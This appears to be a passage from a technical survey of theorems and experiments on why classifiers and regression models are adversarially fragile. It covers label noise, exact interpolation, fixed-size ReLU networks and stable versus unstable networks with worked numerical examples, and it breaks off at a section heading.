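A classifier can fit wrong labels without increasing its test error. If it is wrong only at the mislabelled training inputs, and inputs have a continuous distribution, a new input will almost never be identical to one of them. Practical methods also assign the wrong label to some region around each mislabelled example, so test error depends on the size of these regions.

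Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, analysed exact-fitting methods that keep the regions affected by wrong labels small. One of them, simplicial interpolation, divides the space between the training inputs into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. It interpolates the labels 0 and 1 linearly between the corners of each simplex and predicts 1 wherever the result exceeds 1/2. Suppose the true label is 0 throughout a simplex, but one corner has the wrong label 1. The interpolated value falls from 1 at this corner to 0 on the opposite face, so the method wrongly predicts 1 only in a half-size copy of the simplex at that corner, which has 1/2ᵈ of the simplex's volume in d dimensions.

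At d = 20, this is less than a millionth of the simplex. But whatever d is, moving slightly more than halfway from any point in the simplex to the bad corner is enough to reach an error.

Belkin and colleagues also proved a general theorem. It assumes that the inputs have a positive density on a bounded, closed domain, and that every input has some chance of being given a label other than its most probable one. Let Aₙ be the set of inputs where a classifier that fits n training examples exactly disagrees with the most probable label. If the classifier is consistent, meaning that its test error approaches the lowest achievable as n grows, then the probability that an input falls in Aₙ tends to zero. Yet for any distance ε and any probability below 1, once n is large enough, there is at least that probability that every point in the domain is within ε of Aₙ.

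The proof covers the domain with finitely many balls of radius ε. With enough data, each ball almost certainly contains a mislabelled training example, which the classifier gets wrong. Every point in the domain is then within 2ε of an error. This is close to what Szegedy and colleagues conjectured in 2013, though with any finite training set there can be gaps between the errors. The theorem gives no useful rate, and the number of balls needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

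In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well. Zhang and colleagues showed in experiments with partly random labels that this does not always happen. In *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) observed that a ResNet overfits benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. They also showed that label noise can increase test error when a model does not have many more parameters than training examples. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is an intermediate case. If 1% of labels are wrong in both training and test data, its test error approaches 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98%, compared with 1% for the best possible classifier.

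### Theorems for any classifier that fits exactly

Sanyal and colleagues turned the argument about neighbours into a theorem that covers every classifier that fits its training labels exactly, whatever its architecture or training method. The conditions are as follows, where r is the permitted change.

- There is a finite set of K balls of radius r/2 that together contain at least a share c₁ of the data.
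- Each ball has probability at least c₂/K, where c₂ is at most c₁.
- All the inputs in a ball have the same true label.
- Each training label is flipped independently with probability η, and the number of examples is at least (K/(ηc₂))·log(K/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the adversarial risk at size r is then at least c₁. The proof applies the formula from the worked example to each ball. The chance that a given ball contains no mislabelled example is at most δ/K, so the chance that any of the K balls lacks one is at most δ. Otherwise, every input in the balls is within r of an error.

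The theorem needs compact groups of data, each well away from the other class. Nobody has shown that MNIST or CIFAR-10 has this structure at the input change sizes that matter. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) drops the requirements that each ball hold enough data and contain only one class. Its version applies to any compact set C with positive probability μ(C). If N balls of radius r/2 are enough to cover C, and the number of examples is at least (8N/(μ(C)η))·log(2N/δ), then the adversarial risk is at least μ(C)/4 with probability at least 1 − δ.

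The factor of a quarter comes from halving twice. With two classes, one accounts for at least half of the probability in C. The balls that each hold very little of this class together contain at most half of it, so they can be ignored. The remaining balls therefore hold at least a quarter of C's probability, and with enough data each contains a mislabelled example of that class.

To compare the two theorems, suppose 1,000 equally probable balls, each with a single true class, cover all the data. With 1% label noise and 95% confidence, the figures are:

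| | Sanyal and colleagues | Paleka and Sanyal |
|---|---|---|
| Examples required | about 990,000 | about 8.5 million |
| Guaranteed adversarial risk | 100% | 25% |

With 60,000 examples, neither theorem applies. The formula for a single neighbourhood still gives an expected adversarial risk of at least 45%, because about 45% of the neighbourhoods would contain a mislabelled example.

The greater difficulty is the number of balls. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem needs about 10⁷⁸⁴ examples if C is the whole range of possible MNIST images and r is 0.2 per pixel. Their estimate is rough. Dividing the range into cubes of side 0.2 gives 5⁷⁸⁴ cubes, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, but neither number of examples is attainable. Real images occupy a small part of this range, so a better choice of C would need fewer balls, though it is unknown how many fewer.

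A better proof could not remove this difficulty without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal consider inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, where the true label depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. They prove that with 1.01ᵈ training examples and any rate of label noise below 100%, there is very probably a classifier that fits every label and whose adversarial risk, for changes shorter than 1/4, tends to zero as d grows. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so the classifier can confine each wrong label to a tiny region that few inputs can reach with such small changes. At d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, 1.01ᵈ is about 19 trillion.

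At realistic sample sizes, wrong labels and exact fit therefore explain fragility only if the data cluster or the training method favours classifiers in which each mislabelled point creates errors close to many other points. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate the second possibility with data on a horizontal line in the plane. Some classifiers give the wrong label only in a tiny interval around each mislabelled point. Others give it in a T-shaped region, whose stem touches the line at the mislabelled point and whose wide bar lies just above the line. Both kinds can fit the data exactly, but a small upward change causes an error at the many points under a wide bar. About 1/η examples are then enough for a substantial adversarial risk. Paleka and Sanyal present this as something that might happen in networks, but they do not claim to have proved that it does.

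### Random and human label errors in experiments

Sanyal and colleagues first used an artificial task, with 4,000 training examples made by adding Gaussian noise to one image of a 0 and one of a 1. They flipped a share of the labels and trained a four-layer network, then attacked it with projected gradient descent, allowing changes of up to 64/255 per pixel. When the Gaussian noise was weak, the examples of each digit were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels, and both its test error and its adversarial error stayed low. With stronger noise, the examples differed enough for the network to fit every label. At a variance of 1, test error stayed very close to zero over a range of flip rates while adversarial error jumped.

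In the network's last hidden layer, most of the successful attacks ended up close to mislabelled training examples from the original digit's class, as expected if the argument is right. At iteration 20, the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones. It had far fewer adversarial examples then than at iteration 160, when it had fitted all the labels.

The same pattern appeared on the full MNIST dataset, where adversarial error rose sharply with the share of random labels and test error rose much more slowly. On CIFAR-10, the effect in a DenseNet121 network was far stronger than the theorems can explain. Paleka and Sanyal read from these results that adversarial error reached about 80% with 70% label noise and changes of 0.001, or with 10% noise and changes of 0.004. If the number of balls grows as (1/r)ᵏ for data of dimension k, this trade-off implies 4ᵏ ≈ 7, or k ≈ 1.4.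 That dimension is implausibly low for photographs, so the network must be amplifying the effect of each wrong label.

Sanyal and colleagues also gave random labels to 15% of MNIST and compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which trains on altered inputs. Ordinary training fitted every label. Adversarial training left 997 training examples misclassified, 994 of them from the randomised set. This supports only a partial link between robustness and not fitting noise. If the experiment used all 60,000 training images, the randomised set had about 9,000, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the wrong labels.

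Random label errors are unusually harmful. Paleka and Sanyal prove that if an opponent could guarantee a certain adversarial risk by choosing which mislabelled examples to insert, random errors guarantee at least half that risk, given twice the permitted change and a logarithmic factor more data. Human errors did less damage to robustness than random ones when Paleka and Sanyal compared the two on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three annotators had labelled each image, and the majority label was wrong on about 9% of CIFAR-10 images and 40% of CIFAR-100 images. They trained ResNet34 networks to fit these labels exactly, then did the same with equal rates of random errors and with the original labels. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

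A likely reason is that people tend to mislabel unusual images. The mislabelled CIFAR-10 images had above-average memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a network does on an image when that image is left out of training. Images with high scores have few similar images in the data, so p in the formula above is small for the mislabelled images.

These results suggest that wrong labels are not the main cause of fragility in ordinary image classifiers. If human errors on 9% of CIFAR-10 images barely affect robustness, the errors in the original labels, which are presumably far fewer, are unlikely to explain most of the fragility.

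### Noise in regression, and why more data can hurt

In regression, where the labels are real numbers, the cost of fitting noise is known more precisely. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, consider inputs in [0, 1]ᵈ, with a density bounded above and below, and labels Yᵢ = f*(Xᵢ) + ξᵢ. The true function f* has smoothness β, and the noise ξᵢ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. An estimate f̂ fits to within a tolerance δ if |f̂(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ| ≤ δ at every training point, so δ = 0 is exact fit. The risk at size r is

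E[ max (f̂(x′) − f*(X))² over all x′ within r of X ].

Without any requirement to fit the data, the best achievable risk for the hardest f* is of order r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)). The first part comes from the change to the input, and the second from having only n examples. For estimates that fit to within δ, Peng and Yang prove a lower bound with an additional noise term:

∫ E[ max (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊² over training points i within r of x ] dx,

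where (t)₊ means max(t, 0). To see where this term comes from, let f* be zero everywhere. The label at Xᵢ is then just ξᵢ, so the estimate must differ from the truth by at least |ξᵢ| − δ there. An opponent who can move x by r chooses the training point within reach that has the largest noise.

The bound is tight up to constant factors. To match it, Peng and Yang take an estimate that is close to optimal throughout each small neighbourhood and change its values only at the training points, by just enough to meet the tolerance. The result is discontinuous, but they show that a continuous version achieves the same rate if each correction is confined to a small enough neighbourhood. These corrections do not worsen the rate when the input is unchanged, so for the same estimate, overfitting can be benign at r = 0 and harmful at r > 0.

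The size of the noise term depends on δ. If δ is above a suitable multiple of √(log n), about the size of the largest of n noise values, the term is negligible and fitting loosely costs nothing in the rate. For exact fit, or any δ below a fixed multiple of σ, it depends on nrᵈ, which is proportional to the average number of training points within reach:

- While nrᵈ is small, the extra risk is of order nrᵈ.
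- Once nrᵈ reaches a constant, the risk no longer tends to zero.
- When nrᵈ exceeds a multiple of log n, the risk grows like log(nrᵈ), without limit.

More data therefore makes an exact fit less robust if r stays the same, because the opponent has more noise values to choose from. The median size of the largest noise value is about 0.7 standard deviations with 1 training point within reach, 1.8 with 10, 2.7 with 100 and 3.4 with 1,000. An estimate that averages over nearby points improves with more data.

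Simulations with one input variable show both effects. The table gives median losses over 100 repetitions for ordinary local polynomial regression and for a version whose weights become infinite at the training points, which forces an exact fit.

| True function, examples and size of change | Ordinary version | Exact fit |
|---|---|---|
| x³ − x, n = 80, r = 0 | 0.072 | 0.093 |
| x³ − x, n = 80, r = 0.05 | 0.158 | 0.827 |
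| x + cos(3x), n = 80, r = 0.1 | 0.191 | 1.233 |
| x + cos(3x), n = 300, r = 0.1 | 0.121 | 2.246 |

Peng and Yang also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, as training error fell, the ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while the error under input changes of up to 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. This result agrees with the theory but doesn't isolate the cause, because longer training changes more than how closely a network fits noise.

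Hao and Zhang (2024) had already proved in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that, for linear regression in the benign overfitting setting, the exact fit with the smallest weights is always adversarially vulnerable, even when the true function is robust. They found similar results for a two-layer network in the regime where training behaves almost linearly. Peng and Yang's bound covers every exact fit, not only the one with the smallest weights.

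The same mechanism applies to classification, but the rates do not. A classifier's error on an input is either 0 or 1, so once one mislabelled example is within reach, further ones make no difference. At a constant noise rate, more data still raises adversarial risk, as in the rise from 45% to 99.8% in the worked example, but the risk levels off at 100%. Gaussian noise also affects every regression label, whereas label noise in classification leaves most labels correct. Squared loss also counts shifts in the output that would not change a class.

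Peng and Yang conclude that no network architecture can make an exact fit optimally robust. That holds in their regression setting, where there is noise and the data fill the input space. The conclusion is weaker for images because they have many dimensions. If 60,000 training points are spread evenly over a unit cube, an average of one lies within L-infinity distance r of an input when r ≈ 0.002 in 2 dimensions, but r must be about 0.49 in 784 dimensions.

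### Fragility without wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that correcting wrong labels does not alone make classifiers robust. They trained networks on clearly separated clusters of points in the plane, all correctly labelled, and found that the decision boundaries ran much closer to the clusters than those of a nearest-neighbour classifier. They also compared two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100. One was trained on broad categories, and the other on the finer classes within them, with its scores then added up by category. The network trained on finer classes had a lower adversarial error at every size of change tested, although no labels had been corrected. They attribute the remaining fragility to the way standard training favours simple boundaries.

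Exact fit can also reduce robustness when the labels contain no noise. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies linear regression with Gaussian inputs, more coordinates than examples, and correct labels y = θ*·x, where the true weight vector θ* has length 1. An opponent may add to an input any change perpendicular to θ* with L2 length up to ε, which leaves the true y unchanged.

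Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm. Its weight vector has a component along θ* that is too short and a perpendicular component that should be zero. The opponent's changes affect the prediction only through the perpendicular component. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖θ‖₂² to the training loss, which prevents an exact fit. As λ rises from zero, the perpendicular error falls faster than the error along θ* grows. With twice as many coordinates as examples and ε = 0.4, the formulas give these values in the limit of large samples.

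| | Exact fit | Ridge, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error along θ* | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Squared error perpendicular to θ* | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary risk | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Risk under attack | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Ridge regression does slightly worse on ordinary inputs and slightly better under attack. The example shows that exact fit can do harm even without noise, but the gain is under 3%, so it doesn't show that the harm is large.

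Donhauser and colleagues found the same effect for classification in simulations of adversarially trained logistic regression, where both the ridge penalty and early stopping reduced the risk under attack. Some of the input changes used in training could cross the true boundary, and the model was then trained to give a wrong answer, so these simulations are less clearly free of noise. They also trained shallow networks to distinguish 1s from 3s in a cleaned version of MNIST, and early stopping again improved robust accuracy.

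Fitting correct labels exactly does not by itself make a model fragile. In the regression example, the fragility comes from the particular exact fit that gradient descent reaches. θ* also fits every training label exactly, and the permitted changes don't affect its predictions.

*The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) gives a noise-free model in which a predictor that does not fit the training labels is less robust than one that does. Each input has one informative coordinate, with variance γ, and d irrelevant ones. The training inputs' irrelevant parts are all perpendicular to each other, so any predictor built from these inputs puts some weight on the irrelevant coordinates. With γ = 100, d = 50,000 and 500 examples, the smallest-norm exact fit has a test error of 0.2525, and its weights on the irrelevant coordinates have a length of 0.05. On random inputs, these weights add an error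 with a standard deviation of only 0.05. But an opponent who moves the input by 10 in the direction of these weights, less than 5% of a typical input's length, shifts the prediction by 0.5. The best predictor built from the same examples overshoots the training labels and has a test error of about 0.01, but its irrelevant weights are about twice as long, so the same opponent can shift its prediction by about 1.

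## Fixed-size networks and perturbations of two coordinates

A network can also be fragile because it is too small. If the true rule is too complicated for the network but one input coordinate happens to determine the label, the network can fit every example using that coordinate alone. A tiny change to the coordinate then reverses its output. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, construct problems in which every network of a given size fails in a similar way, even though all the labels are correct and a larger network is accurate and stable. They offer this to explain why deep learning produces unstable classifiers. The construction needs only two input coordinates, and the proof is mostly counting.

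### The theorem

The networks have ReLU units, one output and at least one hidden layer. A fixed size means a fixed number of layers and of units in each layer, while training may set the weights to any values. With N₁, …, N_{L−1} units in the hidden layers, let

M = (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1) ⋯ (N_{L−1} + 1).

The true label f(x) is 0 or 1 for each input x in [0, 1]ᵈ, where d ≥ 2.

The theorem covers an uncountable collection of rules f, meaning a collection too large to list, like the points of an interval. For each of these rules, any norm and any ε > 0, there is an uncountable family of data distributions with the following property. Choose any distribution in the family, any network size, any probability p between 0 and 1, and any whole number q ≥ 1. Then draw r training examples and s validation examples, where

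r + s ≥ C · max{p⁻³, (qM)^(3/2)}

and C is a constant. With probability greater than 1 − p, all of these statements hold:

- Some network of the chosen size outputs the correct label for every training and validation example.
- For every network φ of that size, there are at least q of these examples and uncountably many changes v such that ‖v‖ < ε, |supp(v)| ≤ 2, and |φ(x + v) − f(x + v)| ≥ 1/2 for all q examples x.
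- Some network ψ, which may be much larger, outputs the correct label at every input within (C·max(r, s)/p)⁻⁴ of an example in the L-infinity norm.

Each v in the second statement is a universal perturbation, and the network is wrong about the altered input's true label, f(x + v). Applying a threshold or any other monotone function to the output doesn't change the result. The number of examples depends on the size of the network, but the distribution does not.

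### A small network that fits every label

The construction uses a parameter a, between 1/2 and 1, to set the labelling rule and a parameter κ, between 1/4 and 3/4, to set the distribution. Varying them produces the uncountable collections in the theorem. The case a = 1 and κ = 1/2 shows how the construction works.

The true label is 1 if 1/x₁, rounded up, is odd, and 0 if it is even. This divides the input space into vertical stripes with borders at x₁ = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The labels alternate from stripe to stripe, and the stripes become narrower towards x₁ = 0. The data consist of one point in each stripe:

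- for odd k, the point (1/(k + 1/2), 0), with label 0
- for even k, the point (1/(k + 1/2), δ), with label 1

Any further coordinates are 0. For the L2 and L-infinity norms, δ is ε/2. Points 2j − 1 and 2j have equal probabilities, proportional to j^(−3/2), so the first two points each have a probability of about 19% and the next two about 7%.

The true label depends only on x₁, but at every data point it can also be computed from x₂. A network that computes max(x₂/δ, 0) therefore labels all of these points correctly. The table shows the first four points for δ = 0.01, before and after adding (0.001, −0.01) to each.

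| k | Input | True label, before and after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.667, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.400, 0.01) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.286, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.222, 0.01) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The change sets the second coordinate of every even point to zero, which makes the network mislabel all of them. Adding δ to the second coordinate instead makes the network mislabel every odd point. With a threshold of 1/2, the robust radius is δ/2 at every data point.

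The first coordinate of the change can be any value ω ≥ 0, not just 0.001, as long as it doesn't move the input across a border between stripes. The border to the right of the k-th point is 1/(k(2k + 1)) away, which is 0.00101 for k = 22 and 0.00085 for k = 24. A shift of 0.001 is therefore small enough for the even points up to the 22nd, but later ones need a smaller shift. Any finite sample has a last point, so an interval of values of ω works for all its even points at once. The changes (ω, −δ, 0, …, 0) with ω in this interval form an uncountable perturbation family.

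A network of any size can compute this function. One unit in the first layer computes x₂/δ, one unit in each later layer passes the result on, and all other weights are zero. Zhang and colleagues' construction for fitting arbitrary labels needs more weights as the number of examples grows, but here one unit per layer fits infinitely many points. Bastounis and colleagues describe the second coordinate as a feature that correlates well with the label but is unstable.

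### Why every network of that size fails

The proof shows that a different network still fails even if it also uses x₁ or combines the coordinates in a complicated way, because no network of fixed size can fit enough stripes without the second coordinate.

The output of a ReLU network along a straight line consists of finitely many linear pieces. Petersen and Zech describe counting these pieces as a traditional way to study the limits of such networks. On the line where every coordinate except x₁ is 0, each unit in the first hidden layer receives a linear function of x₁ and switches on or off at most once, so the N₁ units divide the line into at most N₁ + 1 intervals. Within each interval, the inputs to the second layer are linear in x₁, so its N₂ units divide the interval into at most N₂ + 1 parts. Repeating this argument for the remaining layers gives at most M pieces, where M is the product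 of Nᵢ + 1 over all hidden layers. One hidden layer of 100 units allows at most 101 pieces, and two such layers allow 10,201.

*Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) uses a similar count that also covers units with piecewise polynomial activations. For ReLUs, its bound is slightly looser because each layer multiplies it by twice the layer's width, rather than by the width plus one as here.

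On a single piece, the output only rises, only falls or stays constant, so it crosses a threshold at most once. Correctly classifying three consecutive points on that piece with labels 0, 1 and 0 would require two crossings, so the network gets at least one of them wrong. More generally, if 3m consecutive points on the same piece have alternating labels, the network gets at least m of them wrong.

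The full argument for an arbitrary network φ has five steps.

1. Remove repeated examples and sort the rest by first coordinate. Some neighbours have the same label because the sample skips points. With n distinct points, however, the chance that no more than a fifth of neighbouring pairs have different labels is at most e^(−n/100). A large enough sample therefore very probably contains 6qM points whose labels alternate.
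2. Choose a shift ω smaller than δ and small enough that no sampled point crosses a border. Move each of the 6qM points to (x₁ + ω, 0, …, 0), which leaves its true label unchanged.
3. All the moved points lie on one line, where φ has at most M pieces. At least one piece therefore contains 6q or more consecutive points, and φ is wrong about at least 2q of them.
4. The set of points that φ gets wrong may depend on ω. But 6qM points have only finitely many subsets, while there are uncountably many values of ω. By the pigeonhole principle, at least one subset must occur for uncountably many values.
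5. This subset contains at least 2q points, so it includes at least q even points or at least q odd points. Keep a group that has at least q.

The last step determines which coordinates the perturbations change. An even point starts at (x₁, δ, 0, …), so moving it to (x₁ + ω, 0, 0, …) requires adding (ω, −δ, 0, …, 0), which changes two coordinates when ω > 0. An odd point starts with x₂ = 0, so the perturbation is (ω, 0, …, 0), which changes only one. Since ω is less than δ and δ is ε/2, both perturbations are shorter than ε in the L2 norm. For other norms, the proof uses a suitably adjusted δ.

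If the network fits every label, changing only the second coordinate is enough to make it misclassify points. When ω = 0, the odd points do not move, so the network still classifies them correctly. Its errors, of which there are at least 2q, must therefore all be on even points, where the change (0, −δ, 0, …, 0) causes them. Shifting x₁ as well extends this single change to an uncountable family.

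The guarantee is weaker for a network that does not fit every label. A network that always outputs 1 misclassifies every odd point both before and after a tiny shift in x₁. These shifts satisfy the second statement of the theorem, although they do not cause the errors. The theorem therefore implies that a network of fixed size is either inaccurate on some examples or accurate on all of them but unstable on some.

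### Constructed data and very large samples

The theorem uses a specially constructed training set, as Bungert, Higham and Thesing (2026) note in *Adversarial robustness of artificial intelligence*, the editorial for the journal issue containing the paper. The true labeling rule divides the inputs into infinitely many stripes, and the second coordinate alone is enough to determine the label. The result shows that limited size can force an accurate network to be fragile, but it gives no evidence that photographs have a similar structure.

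This result differs from the classical no-free-lunch theorem, by which every learning algorithm predicts badly on some problem. Here, a small network predicts perfectly on the sampled data but is unstable. The instability does not depend on high dimension, since perturbing two coordinates is enough. Bastounis and colleagues say their techniques can give similar results for variants of the ReLU, such as the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope where the ReLU is flat.

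The theorem also requires far more examples than most datasets contain. The constant C must be at least 64/c₁⁶, where c₁ = (1 − e^(−0.383))/2 ≈ 0.159, so C is at least about 3.96 million. For one hidden layer of 100 units, M is 101 and 101^(3/2) is about 1,015. With q = 1 and p = 0.1, the condition therefore requires at least about 4.0 billion examples.

Much of this number comes from a loose variance bound in the proof. The exponent 3/2 arises because n draws from this distribution produce only about n^(2/3) distinct points. To show that there are enough distinct points, the proof uses the sample size as an upper bound on the variance of their number. It also cites a smaller bound, the expected number of distinct points. With that bound, about 11,000 examples would be enough for this step at p = 0.1. The step involving the network's width, which needs a constant of only about 9,500, would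 then become the limiting one.

| Hidden layers | M | Examples, as stated | Examples, with the smaller bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 units | 101 | 4.0 billion | 9.6 million |
| One of 1,000 units | 1,001 | 125 billion | 300 million |
| Two of 100 units | 10,201 | 4.1 trillion | 9.7 billion |
| Ten of 100 units | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 4.6 × 10³⁶ | 1.1 × 10³⁴ |

The required dataset size grows with the 3/2 power of the product of the layer widths, each increased by one, so it quickly becomes impractical as layers are added. Even with the smaller bound, no real dataset is large enough for the ten-layer network in the table. Deep networks trained on MNIST's 60,000 images also have adversarial examples, so the theorem cannot explain adversarial examples in general.

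The theorem also guarantees few failures, only one at 4.0 billion examples and 100 units. Bastounis and colleagues argue that more data can make the problem worse, because a network that fits its training examples can start to fail at inputs arbitrarily close to them. But the guaranteed number of failures rises only as the 2/3 power of the sample size. With a thousand times as many examples, the theorem guarantees 100 failures, so their share of the sample falls by a factor of ten.

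### The larger stable network

The stable network ψ uses only the first coordinate. For each even point, four ReLUs form a flat-topped bump that equals 1 in a small interval around the point's x₁ and falls to 0 before the neighbouring odd points. Changes to x₂ don't affect the output, so ψ still classifies correctly under the perturbations that make the smaller networks fail.

Its guaranteed radius in the first coordinate is (Cn/p)⁻⁴, where n is the larger of r and s, so ten times as much data makes the radius 10,000 times smaller. The largest k in a sample grows roughly like n², because points with large k are only moderately rare. The stripe around the k-th point is 1/(k(k + 1)) wide, so the width of the narrowest stripe in the sample shrinks roughly like n⁻⁴.

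For 4.0 billion examples, nearly all used for training, and p = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶⁹. A better construction could increase it, but not by enough to matter in practice. In a typical sample of this size, the point with the highest k is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ from the nearest true border, too close for standard 64-bit arithmetic to distinguish the two. No classifier that is right on both sides of that border could have a larger robust radius at that point.

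The theorem therefore compares stability at two very different scales. Bastounis and colleagues fix ε, the limit on the size of harmful changes, before any data are drawn, for example at 0.02. They guarantee ψ's stability only within a far smaller radius that depends on the sample. Because ψ ignores x₂, much larger changes to that coordinate don't affect its output, but a change of 0.02 to x₁ can move an input across many stripes and change its true label.

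The stripes become arbitrarily narrow, so no single positive radius works for every possible data point. In *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, Liu and Hansen (2025) propose another measure of stability for labelling rules that jump at a border and so have an infinite Lipschitz constant.

The stable network in the proof also has about 1.3 × 10²⁸ hidden units in this example, because it has bumps for all the points that a sample is likely to contain. For a network made for one particular sample, about 9 million units would be enough, because two ReLUs can form a ramp between neighbouring points with different labels, and 4.0 billion draws contain about 4.5 million distinct points on average.

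Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a stable network's size must change with the data. This is true of their construction, but not of every problem where unstable networks arise, since a later paper gives cases where a stable network of the same size exists.

### Adversarial training at a fixed size

Bastounis and colleagues claim that adversarial training, which trains on the most harmful permitted version of each input, cannot solve the problem for networks of a fixed size. They also claim that it must reduce performance if it increases stability. Their reason is that the second statement of the theorem covers every network of the chosen size, regardless of the loss function or training method. The same reasoning applies to penalties on large weights.

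The claim is correct if solving the problem means reaching full accuracy and full stability on a large enough sample. A counting argument gives a similar limit for the whole distribution. Suppose an opponent sets x₂ to 0 for every input, a change of at most δ. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units can then switch its answer at most 101 times along the line. The points form pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, where the two members of each pair have opposite labels and equal probability. Getting both points right in m pairs takes a switch within each pair and another between one pair and the next, or at least 2m − 1 switches. The network can therefore get at most 51 pairs right, and it makes at least one error on each remaining pair. Even if it gets the 51 most probable pairs right, its error under attack is at least 5.3%.

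No training method can get below this minimum, which is 1.7% for a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and about 0.5% for one with two hidden layers of 100 units each.

But some networks of the same size are much more stable than max(x₂/δ, 0), and greater stability does not always reduce accuracy. Let z(x₁) be a zigzag function made from 98 ReLUs. It crosses the threshold of 1/2 at each border between the first 99 stripes and is 0 for all smaller x₁. Adding one more unit gives the score

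z(x₁) + 200·max(x₂/δ − 100x₁, 0).

For the first 99 points, z already gives the correct label. At the odd points, 100x₁ is greater than 1, so the extra unit stays off even if an opponent raises x₂ from 0 to δ. At the even points, the unit may turn on, but this only moves the score further towards the correct label, 1. From the 100th point onwards, z is 0 and the extra unit separates the even points from the odd ones.

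This network classifies every data point correctly, and an opponent who can change x₂ by up to δ can fool it only on points from the 100th onwards. The table compares it with the original network and with one that uses 100 ReLUs to make a zigzag in x₁ alone.

| Network with at most 100 hidden units | Ordinary error | Error when x₂ can change by up to δ |
|---|---|---|
| max(x₂/δ, 0) | 0% | 100% |
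| Zigzag plus one unit for x₂ | 0% | 10.8% |
| Zigzag in x₁ only | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Moving from the first network to the second reduces the error under attack from 100% to 10.8% with no loss of accuracy. The claim that greater stability must reduce performance is therefore too strong. Moving from the second network to the third reduces the error under attack further but loses some ordinary accuracy. The theorem doesn't model the training process, so it is unknown whether adversarial training would find the second or third network.

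In the later paper *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) are less pessimistic. They describe adversarial training as a potential remedy for the instability in their own construction, although checking all nearby inputs could take an overwhelming amount of computation in high dimensions.

### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can compute

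The 2021 paper also proves a separate theorem about computation, which does not require the network to be stable. It uses the same points, with at least 3M training examples, and assumes that an algorithm can request their coordinates to any finite accuracy but never receives them exactly. If δ is positive, however small, a network of the chosen size can fit every label. If δ is exactly 0, the points lie on a line and every such network has an error of at least 1/2 on at least one of them. An algorithm that has read only finitely many digits cannot rule out either case, yet the correct outputs in the two cases differ by almost 1/2. Bastounis and colleagues deduce that for any algorithm, including a randomised one, and any probability p below 1/2, there are training sets on which, with probability greater than p, its outputs differ by about 1/4 or more from those of any network that nearly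 minimises the loss. The result depends on the data being inexact, because a program that treats the stored numbers as exact can check whether δ is 0. It holds even if training does not get stuck in a local minimum. *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) studies related barriers for inverse problems, such as reconstructing an image from measurements.

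## Stable and unstable networks that agree on every label

A network can be fragile even when its architecture is large enough for a stable solution. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis and colleagues, 2023) constructs problems that two networks of the same architecture both solve without error. One is stable, while the other changes its answer on nearly half of the examples when the inputs change slightly. In Bastounis and colleagues' 2021 fixed-size theorem, by contrast, the stable network may need to be much larger. The 2023 result raises the question of whether training loss, validation loss or weight size can distinguish a stable network from an unstable one.

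### The theorem

Inputs have n coordinates between −1 and 1, and labels are 0 or 1. The first hidden layer has at least 2n units, which can be ReLUs. The output unit returns 1 if its input is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The loss can be any function of this output and the recorded label that is zero only when the two agree.

Choose ε between 0 and √n − 1. For an uncountable family of data distributions, the following statements hold for M independent training and validation examples and any L2 length r below ε/(2√n):

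- Some network f has zero loss on all M examples. For any q between 0 and 1/2, there is a probability of at least 1 − e^(−2q²M) that changes no longer than r can alter f's answer on at least (1/2 − q)M of them, rounded down.
- A random change from the ball of radius r alters f's answer on any one of these unstable examples with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ. It alters the answers on m of them at once with a probability of at least 1 − m/2ⁿ.
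- Another network g, with the same architecture, also has zero loss. No change of length r or less alters its answer on any of the examples, however many there are.
- The weights and biases of f and g can be arbitrarily close.

With 1,000 examples and q = 0.1, the probability that fewer than 400 examples are unstable is at most e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. In 20 dimensions, 2ⁿ is 1,048,576, so a random change alters the answer on a given unstable example more than 99.9999% of the time. A single random change alters the answers on 400 unstable examples all at once with a probability of at least 99.96%. By contrast, random noise of the same length as an adversarial change rarely alters the answers of networks trained on images.

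### Data on the decision boundary

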